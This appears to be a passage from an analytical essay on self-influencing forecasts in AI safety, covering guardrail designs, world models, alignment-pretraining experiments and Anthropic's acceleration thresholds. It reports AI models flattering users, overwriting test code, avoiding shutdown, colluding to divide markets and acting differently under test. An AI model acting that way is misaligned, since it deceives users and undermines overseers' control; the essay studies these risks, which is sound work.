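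Under the proposal, the world model should, where feasible, overstate the system's possible effects, as a bridge designer assumes heavier lorries than the bridge is likely to carry. The proposal also assumes that powerful AI will create situations nobody has seen before. This allows for surprises in principle, but it is hard to know how much to overstate the effects when the surprises come from people.

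Some who favour the approach would rather leave human behaviour out of the model where possible. People are harder to model than machines, and an AI system with a good model of people could use it to manipulate them or to mislead those who check its work. Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its bus network. If the system models only roads, timetables and costs, a design that impresses the city's planners is probably good, but if it also models what impresses planners, the design may only look good. However, some residents will sell their cars or move house once the routes open, so a model that leaves residents out can't predict whether the buses will be full.

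The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on the approach through a programme that Dalrymple first led. According to the programme's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields. In November 2025 the agency stopped looking for a team to do the machine-learning part, because many of the necessary abilities now seemed likely to arrive soon without one (ARIA 2025). It has moved its effort to the software tools, and the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI* programme page). In a separate call, ARIA had invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how society could govern such systems (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI* funding page).

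ARIA's reason for the change was unrelated to modelling people, so the change is little evidence about whether anyone can model them. But a world model for chips or software can leave out most of society. In other fields, world models with formal guarantees are still a research aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists them as a research area, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents verifiable world models as a "vision" for the next generation of AI agents.

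### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system, called the Scientist AI, that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. The paper sets out requirements and proofs for the design, but nobody has yet trained a system that meets all the requirements.

The predictor answers questions with probabilities. Its training data separate facts that someone has measured or proved from records of what someone said. If a newspaper reports that a bank is sound, the data record that the newspaper reported it, and the predictor has to estimate separately how likely the report is to be true. Its answers are meant to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give, starting from a broad range of possible explanations and updating on all the data.

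Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. This removes the incentive that led a newspaper to announce that a bank run was certain because doing so improved its score. Developers are also not allowed to choose between versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release, since a version that made the world more predictable would have an advantage. They can use later events in a new round of training, but only as ordinary observations.

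Accuracy alone would not stop a predictor from steering events. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of a step up equals the probability the predictor publishes, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. A predictor that published 75% whenever the number was below 10, and 25% whenever it was above 10, would hold the number near 10 and be accurate every time. They show that a predictor cannot do this if it treats mirror-image futures alike, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. This condition does not rule out all steering, because the predictor could still hold the number near zero, which is its own mirror image.

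The predictor treats publishing a prediction as an action that may change the outcome. For a bank run, it estimates how likely the run would be if the system published 10%, 20%, and so on. Software around the predictor then looks for a figure that would still be correct after publication. If there are several, such as 10%, 60% and 90%, the software chooses by an explicit rule that people can inspect. For example, a rule of choosing the least predicted harm would lead it to publish 10%. If no figure would be correct, the software can publish the one that comes closest. In the wheat market where growers all switched crops at $5, it would forecast $5 and miss by $2.

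This is a sensible way to handle published forecasts, and it makes the choice between outcomes visible, but someone still has to write the rule. If the rule counts every bank run as a harm, the software will select forecasts that calm depositors, even when their bank ought to close.

### How the guardrail decides

The predictor can also screen the actions of another AI system that does have goals. Let H be a harmful event that the designers have specified. The guardrail compares the chance of H if the action goes ahead with the chance if the system does nothing, and blocks the action when

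log[P(H | act) / (1 − P(H | act))] − log[P(H | do nothing) / (1 − P(H | do nothing))] ≥ α.

The guardrail blocks an action that would multiply the odds of harm by a set factor or more. Suppose the factor is five, so that α is about 1.6, and H is a run on a bank. If the predicted chance of a run is 0.2% when the bank stays silent and 0.4% when it sends customers a certain message, the message doubles the odds and the guardrail allows it. If the message would raise the chance to 5%, it multiplies the odds by 26 and the guardrail blocks it. The guardrail would block any message that raised the predicted chance to about 1% or more.

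A limit on how much an action may multiply the odds of harm can be too loose when the danger is already high. In the middle of a panic, a message that raises the chance of a bank run from 40% to 70% multiplies the odds by only 3.5, so it passes. The designers could lower the limit to two, but then the guardrail would block an action that raised a risk from one in a million to three in a million.

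Small steps that are each approved can also add up to a large risk. If ten messages each doubled the odds of a run, they would raise its probability from 0.2% to about 67%, though each message would pass a fivefold limit. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the system a total risk budget for all its actions, but they leave the details to future work.

The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. The paper notes that situations where inaction carries its own risk need a separate analysis. These are common when people are watching. A bank that has always answered rumours within an hour may frighten its customers by staying silent, and customers who know that a guardrail screens the bank's messages may take silence as a sign that a message failed the check.

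### What the proof leaves out

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would let through too much harm. It states that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users before severe harm occurred on that scale. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. They expect C to be small because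 nothing in training rewards harm. Neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice.

The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data as the predictor. If a hazard can't be inferred from those data, the ideal reasoner misses it too, and the predictor does not count as dangerous under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues state that their work does not cover harm from honest errors due to missing data. It also does not cover whether several such predictors remain safe when they interact.

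That leaves out a lot when the outcomes to be controlled are social. An honest predictor that lacks a single fact about people can misjudge thousands of actions in the same direction. The 10,000 misjudgements in the chatbot example would then probably occur together, even if no hidden goal coordinated them.

The design also requires the mechanisms behind future events to be the same as those behind past ones. This is a natural assumption in physics, and it is defensible for people if the mechanisms are lasting traits. For example, bank customers will probably dislike losing money as much in ten years as they do now, and a model that includes this preference might predict how they will respond to a new rule. Economists tried this approach after Lucas's critique, with only partial success.

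### A bank message and a valve

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent handles a bank's messages to its customers. When withdrawals rise, it proposes to tell customers that their money is safe and that every branch is open. In past data from many banks, a run followed 4 of every 1,000 such messages, so the guardrail predicts a 0.4% chance of a run. The message is sent because this is below the guardrail's 1% limit.

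After some months, customers notice that the bank sends these messages only when withdrawals are high. They now take a message as a sign that other people are withdrawing their money, and the chance of a run after each one rises to 5%. The guardrail still predicts 0.4% and keeps approving the messages. Over 20 messages, the predicted chance of at least one run is about 8%, while the actual chance is 64%. The wording and the bank's accounts have not changed, but the 0.4% estimate came from customers who had not learned when banks send such messages.

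The Scientist AI might avoid this mistake, because it would not have to know that customers had worked out the rule. If it gives that possibility a probability w, its predicted chance of a run is

0.4% × (1 − w) + 5% × w,

which is above 1% as soon as w is more than about 13%. A predictor that had learned from the history of bank runs could easily be that suspicious. This is a real strength of a guardrail that reports its uncertainty honestly. It also has a price. If customers have not in fact noticed anything, the bank loses a useful message on a day when it needed one.

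The guardrail also evaluates only one message at a time. As Bengio and colleagues define it, the comparison changes a single release and leaves the rule for all other cases as it is. But the danger here comes from the rule. The fiftieth message alarms people because of when the bank sent the other forty-nine. Bengio and colleagues also define a measure of risk for the system's whole policy, but the guardrail does not limit it, so somebody has to check or assume that this risk is acceptable. To check it, the bank would have to forecast how its customers will behave once they know a rule they have never knowingly lived under.

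Suppose the same AI agent controls a valve in a chemical plant. In past data, opening the valve to a certain point pushed the pressure downstream above the safe limit 0.4% of the time. The guardrail approves the action, and after a thousand openings the figure is still 0.4%, because earlier openings do not change how the fluid behaves. Corrosion could change the figure, but an inspector can measure corrosion. The plant's staff, however, do learn from earlier openings. If they come to trust the automatic valve, they may start to fill the tanks higher, and the old data will not cover tanks that full.

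### Can the model leave people out?

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that an AI system can't be kept safe this way. To stop any harmful output, he says, a guardrail would have to predict the harm that people do or suffer in response, as well as the physical effects. A safety engineer asked to approve a self-driving taxi or a diagnostic program would raise a long list of objections, many of them about how people behave. Worden adds that theories of society have vague limits and seldom make firm predictions. A guardrail that relies on them must therefore allow for a wide range of outcomes, and will probably block more actions.

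Worden is right that a system which talks to the public needs some model of the public. But he is too pessimistic about social prediction in general, since pollsters and insurers do it well. Prediction is difficult when the AI system's own behavior gives people a new reason to change theirs. One of Worden's examples is a chatbot user who comes to believe that the program has feelings. To prevent harm, a guardrail would have to predict what each reply will lead the user to believe, usually with little evidence about that user's mind. Worden admits that it is unclear what the guardrail should do with such a prediction, except in obvious cases, such as when a user seems to be in a dangerous state. He also suspects that companies would be reluctant to install the guardrail, because the illusion helps attract customers.

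Trivedi and colleagues object that designers usually model other people and programs as part of the environment, which the AI system predicts and exploits, rather than as parties who will respond to its actions. They imagine three competing AI booking services in San Francisco that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. By the end of a Friday evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner. A guardrail that checked each booking separately would probably have approved them all, because one phantom reservation does very little harm. This is a case of interacting predictors, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

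Trivedi and colleagues argue that designers cannot solve this problem by modelling the reactions as well, because the combinations of beliefs, procedures and algorithms are too numerous to model and other parties will adapt to being predicted. The number of combinations does not by itself make prediction impossible, as the record of election polls shows. The argument about adaptation is stronger, especially where many learning systems respond to one another quickly or someone gains by being unpredictable.

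They propose testing AI systems among people and programs that adapt to them, instead of using fixed tests. Such tests would also improve a guardrail. The bank could try its messages on simulated customers that remember a year of them, and might well discover that the fiftieth message causes alarm. But the simulated customers would detect only the kinds of things their designers built them to detect.

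### Physical tasks and worst cases

One response is to limit AI systems to tasks that barely involve people. Worden observes that a steam locomotive runs on rails, so its safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches. An AI system that only controls valves or designs circuits would have a similar advantage. Research has gone furthest on such tasks, and the survey by Wang and colleagues takes its examples mostly from robots, vehicles and simulated environments. But the restriction would rule out advising, teaching, negotiating and most other work in which people talk to AI systems. Developers who accepted it would also have to compete with developers who did not. Some physical tasks also have large social effects. For example, an AI system that designs a much cheaper battery changes what people buy and where they build power stations.

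Cybersecurity, one of ARIA's likely first applications, is full of people who adapt. Even so, a proof that a program never writes outside its own memory covers every possible input, so it remains true whatever input an attacker invents. A controller can try the same approach with society by assuming the worst. It permits an action a only if harm stays unlikely for every reaction r in some set R:

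max over r in R of P(H | s, a, r) < α.

The result depends on which customer reactions R includes. If R includes everything the bank's customers could do, it includes all of them withdrawing their money at once. They could do that whether or not the message is sent, so the controller can permit neither sending it nor staying silent. If R includes only what customers have done before, it omits anything they might do for the first time.

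The method is useful when something limits what people can do, regardless of what they believe. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers and each can withdraw at most $1,000 a day. With $30 million in cash, the bank can survive three days of the worst possible run, which may be long enough to arrange a loan from the central bank. Nobody has to predict how customers will interpret a message. But customers cannot withdraw their savings quickly, even for good reasons, and the bank cannot lend out the $30 million.

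### Small steps and human approval

A controller can also act in small steps, watch what happens and reverse course if necessary. This works best when each step is too small to change what people expect. The bank might send its message to a few hundred customers before sending it to everyone.

However, the trial would only show how customers react when they have seen few such messages, and the danger comes after they have seen many. Evidence from the full programme would also build up slowly. To be 95% confident that the chance of a run is below 1% per message, the bank would need about 300 messages without a run, and customers could learn the rule from those messages. The bank would do better to watch for early signs, such as rising withdrawals in the hour after each message, so that it can stop before a run begins.

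Some results cannot be reversed. For example, a failed bank does not reopen when the messages stop. Trivedi and colleagues warn that a powerful AI system can tip a society into a worse pattern of behaviour, which habits and infrastructure then make difficult or impossible to leave. Switching the system off may not restore the earlier state if people have lost the skills or dismissed the staff they relied on.

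Human approval brings in knowledge that the model may lack. A branch manager who has heard customers joke about the bank's reassuring messages would know that the data were out of date. Approval also gives people affected by a decision someone to complain to. Trivedi and colleagues think that open societies need decisions that people can challenge, even when an AI system's predictions are correct.

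But reviewing takes time. If the bank's system sends 10,000 individual messages a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, reviewing them all takes 83 hours, a day's work for about ten people. Reviewers can also lose the ability to catch mistakes. In another scenario from Trivedi and colleagues, junior radiologists train on scans that an AI system has already marked, while senior ones get out of practice. Both groups then miss the system's errors, and their approval trains the system to treat those errors as correct.

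People are not necessarily better forecasters than the best AI systems either. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and its 0.4% estimate has little basis for a different figure. She is more useful if she has other sources of information and the authority to refuse.

### Do rules on actions escape the problem?

Designers can forbid certain kinds of action regardless of their predicted results. The bank's AI agent might be forbidden to tell customers anything false, or to mention the bank's finances without a regulator's consent. Anyone can check whether the agent followed such a rule by looking at what it did. Customers may learn the rule and change their behaviour, but this cannot make a true message false. A guarantee that the agent follows the rule therefore holds however people react, unlike a guarantee about outcomes.

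Keeping the rule may not protect anyone. The agent could start a bank run with a message in which every word is true. People also adapt to rules on actions, as ambulance services did to their eight-minute target. If an online shop's AI agent must refund every parcel that a customer reports missing, some customers will start to report parcels that have arrived. The shop will lose money even though the agent follows its rule every time.

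AI agents can also get around rules. Many countries forbid companies to agree on prices. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, cite experiments in which AI agents divided a market among themselves without being told to collude. A ban on explicit agreements might not cover this. Pierucci and colleagues propose governing groups of AI agents as institutions govern people, with explicit norms, monitoring while the agents act, records of evidence, and rewards and penalties that make compliance the most profitable option.

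Their scheme has the advantage of not depending on an agent's good intentions. But the designer still has to predict how agents will respond to penalties in order to set ones that make compliance in their interest. Pierucci and colleagues describe this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired result. With AI agents, at least, the designer can run the same situation thousands of times before using a rule, which nobody can do with a bank's customers.

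Rules on actions still reduce how much a controller has to predict, because it needs one forecast when it adopts a rule rather than one for every action. Some rules also have a long record. Societies have banned fraud for centuries, so there is plenty of evidence about how people behave under such a ban, though much less about how AI agents do. Rules also change rarely, so people have time to study and debate their effects before anyone revises them.

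A designer can sometimes choose a rule that does no harm when people learn it. Suppose the bank sends the same reassuring message every Monday, whatever is happening to withdrawals. Customers who learn this rule still can't infer from a message how many other people are taking their money out, so learning it doesn't make a run after a message more likely. But the bank wanted the message so that it could answer rumours, and it can't use a Monday routine to answer one that starts on a Thursday. If it makes exceptions for such rumours, customers will learn that an unscheduled message means other people may be withdrawing their money.

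## Do forecasts about AI change what AI systems and their developers do?

Forecasts about AI probably influence both AI systems and their developers, but researchers have measured the effect only on the systems. In experiments on small language models, ordinary writing about AI made the models choose harmful actions more often, and stories of AI behaving well made them choose such actions much less often. Developers act on forecasts too. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic declared that it had met one of its own safety thresholds because of what it expected from future models. The effect of such forecasts on rival companies is harder to establish because companies keep their research plans secret.

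### Models that read about AI

A language model learns by predicting text. When a developer then has it act as an AI assistant, its behaviour depends partly on what that text implied about how AI assistants behave. The text includes films about murderous computers, research papers on deceptive models, and forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and work secretly for their own ends. If such text makes models behave worse, the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. The researcher Alex Turner wrote about this possibility in 2025 under the name "self-fulfilling misalignment". (A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

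In January 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a narrow version of the idea by training models on invented documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as often cheating on tasks by exploiting flaws in the grading. The documents discussed the cheating but contained no examples of it. Afterwards the models flattered users more and occasionally tried to overwrite the code that tested their programs. Further training of the kind that companies give their products removed the worst of this behaviour.

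In a larger experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first model was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text with most of the material about AI removed, which was about 9% of the text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented articles, lectures and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these showed AI systems acting badly at critical moments, and for the other, they showed AI systems acting well.

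Each model then chose between two actions in each of 4,174 situations. One action was misaligned but useful to an AI system, such as avoiding a shutdown. An AI model had written the situations from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. In one, taken from *AI 2027*, an AI system designs its successor, and the tested model had to decide whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered about two thirds of the situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

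| Training text | Situations the invented documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI from the training data cut the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have made the model more likely to choose badly. But the filter removed science fiction, news and research papers along with forecasts, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from predictions. Tice and colleagues also think the model trained on the filtered data probably knew too little about such situations to see what an AI system might gain by deception.

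Adding more bad examples had much less effect, raising the rate by six points in the situations the documents described and not at all in the others. The added text was about as long as 80,000 reports of 50,000 words each, so one more gloomy forecast can have little effect unless a great many people repeat it.

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further, as companies do before release. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. When the team put such stories near the end of the first stage of training instead, some of the harm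 remained after the later training.

These models were far behind the best of 2026, and they answered two-option questions instead of acting. The team trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The team's later training was also simpler than what the leading companies use. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so test results can be a poor guide to how they will behave after release.

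This kind of reflexivity is easier for a developer to handle than a bank run is for a central bank. A developer can choose what her model is trained on. With about 20,000 hours of work by a high-end chip, she can also train another small model on different text and compare the two, whereas a central bank can't create a second population of depositors who have read different news. People also don't have to stop writing warnings, because adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI, though it lowered scores on general tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

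### Companies that read about AI

*AI 2027* was also a warning to people. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, was now calling for a delay of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. If governments delay it that long, the original scenario will turn out false, as the nonprofit hopes.

A forecast of powerful AI can also make it arrive sooner. Suppose companies would need five years to automate AI research at their present rate of spending, but only two if they all believed a rival might do it in two and borrowed heavily to be first. Then either forecast, five years or two, would come true if everyone believed it.

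Some evidence suggests that companies reason this way. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that its core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is good evidence of what people in the industry believe about one another, but it doesn't show how much the belief speeds them up.

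Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that influence can also work in favour of safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recounts asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterwards. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a leader who draws rivals towards safer practices also draws them towards superintelligence. He adds that candidates may praise a practice mainly because it helps them get hired. The mechanism is believable, but Amodei's own experience of recruiting is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

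### Measuring acceleration and hiding the evidence

From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Based on an index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9 times for Anthropic alone and 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

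METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic was forecasting how rivals would react, since it assumed that those who learned how it had sped up would do the same. That is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without seeing the evidence.

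Rivals might also react to the conclusion, which Anthropic let METR publish. A company that hears that Anthropic is moving twice as fast has a reason to hurry, even if it learns nothing about the methods. Anyone who extends the trend into 2027 has to account for this reaction, though METR didn't have to because it was measuring past progress.

Other forecasters reacted within days. Mowshowitz wrote on 9 November, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that the assessment had moved many people towards expecting powerful AI sooner. The next day, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. A rival that changed its plans would have had little reason to announce it.

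Because of the redactions, the public and most officials must take the conclusion on trust, and companies' own assessments are not always reliable. METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey it cited was too small and its questions too coarse. Letting a few outsiders check the evidence without passing it to competitors is a reasonable compromise, though in this case Anthropic still decided what evidence those outsiders could publish.

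### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold applies when the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. On 9 November it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

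Expectations are worth counting because, by the time a full year of data has shown a doubling, the company has already made two years' worth of progress. Anthropic had admitted to investors a week earlier that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

But a forecast that triggers precautions can make itself wrong, like the epidemic forecast that led to social distancing. If progress would run at 2.2 times the old pace without precautions, and a forecast above 2 requires the company to take precautions that slow it to 1.8, then a forecast of 2.2 leads to 1.8, and a forecast of 1.8 leads to 2.2. Here too, the solution is to forecast what would happen without the precautions.

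The difficulty is probably mild for Anthropic, because the precautions it has planned need not slow research much. They include recording critical development work, using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems, and testing models more thoroughly. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold has reasons to bias the forecast. Precautions are expensive, which gives it a reason to report a figure just under 2, but investors may welcome news that research is speeding up. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than 2. Zinner recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible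 that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against this.

Rivals, investors and regulators could all react to the November announcement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its forecast accounted for those reactions or for Anthropic's own.

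### A six-week delay

At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

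Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller effect. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress implies that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay applies to one training run while the rest of the research continues.

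Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on more capable AI. He proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all leading companies. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model for a later milestone, superintelligence, and estimates a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays would be limited because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Since both sets of estimates come from one forecasting model, their rough agreement does not confirm that model.

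Lifland attributes the two to three days to Anthropic's changed schedule and does not mention how rivals might respond. Their response could easily outweigh so small an effect. A competitor might postpone its own training run to match Anthropic's standard, or buy more chips and try to overtake Anthropic.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a slowdown by American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This goes against the common fear that an American slowdown would let China win. The argument is most convincing while Chinese developers depend heavily on American work, but a long slowdown would give them time and reason to depend on it less.

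At about the same time as the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on new models, as one would expect if safer practices spread from company to company. But people throughout the industry had been calling for a slowdown since the summer, and Pachocki may have been responding to the same worries as Amodei. One reader of Amodei's essay also wondered whether the six weeks were an ordinary gap between training runs, which an outsider can't easily rule out.

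### Should policy rest on forecasts or on resilience?

Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it, and the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on how much of its computing power a company may spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Amodei's proposal depends on forecasts of what a particular model might do, and Larsen and Dean's depends on forecasts of how companies would fare under the cap.

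In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on institutions that can cope with many outcomes. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

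METR's uncertainty illustrates the appeal of preparations that don't depend on a forecast date. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, what used to take two years will take about 18 months. If it is three times as fast, it will take eight months. Anyone writing a rule that depends on the date has to choose between these timetables. A hospital's ability to treat patients when its computers fail is useful on either one, even if publishing the forecast makes companies go faster.

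Developers may also try to evade thresholds. Pachocki suggested limiting perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so that no company would train a model that predicts text better than an agreed level. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one measure among several but warn that developers could game it. They point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. A cap on computing power has a similar weakness, because a company could relabel work on more capable AI as safety research, which Larsen and Dean's auditors would have to catch.

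Supporters of forecasting can reply that resilience also depends on predictions. A government has to decide which harms to prepare for and how soon. If it needs three years to protect its hospitals and the attacks come in one, it would have needed a forecast to start in time. The view that organisations will set the pace of AI's effects is also a prediction, and planners who rely on it will have too little time if it is wrong. Resilience can also change behaviour. Just as families built houses behind levees, hospitals with good backup systems might adopt unreliable AI sooner.

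Building resilience usually requires less precise predictions than halting AI development does. Suppose backup systems cost $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage in a major attack. They are worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 5%, so officials who put it at 20% and at 60% can agree to buy them. Suppose also that halting the training of new models for a year costs $300 billion and would avert a disaster costing $1 trillion. The halt is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 30%, so officials who put that chance at 20% and at 60% would disagree about it.

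That comparison changes if the disaster could be permanent. People who think AI might permanently escape human control will put the damage far above $1 trillion, so a halt may seem justified even if the chance of disaster is 1%. They can also argue that resilience depends on recovering and learning, which a society can do after a cyberattack but perhaps not after losing control of its AI systems. They would still need a conditional forecast of how much a halt would reduce the danger. The estimate that a six-week delay gains two or three days suggests that a costly measure can easily achieve less than people expect.

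The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, a request that both sides could accept. They admit that it is hard to predict how much automation will accelerate progress. Building such tools in advance, like building backup systems for hospitals, makes sense under a wide range of forecasts, but deciding when to use them would require a more precise forecast.
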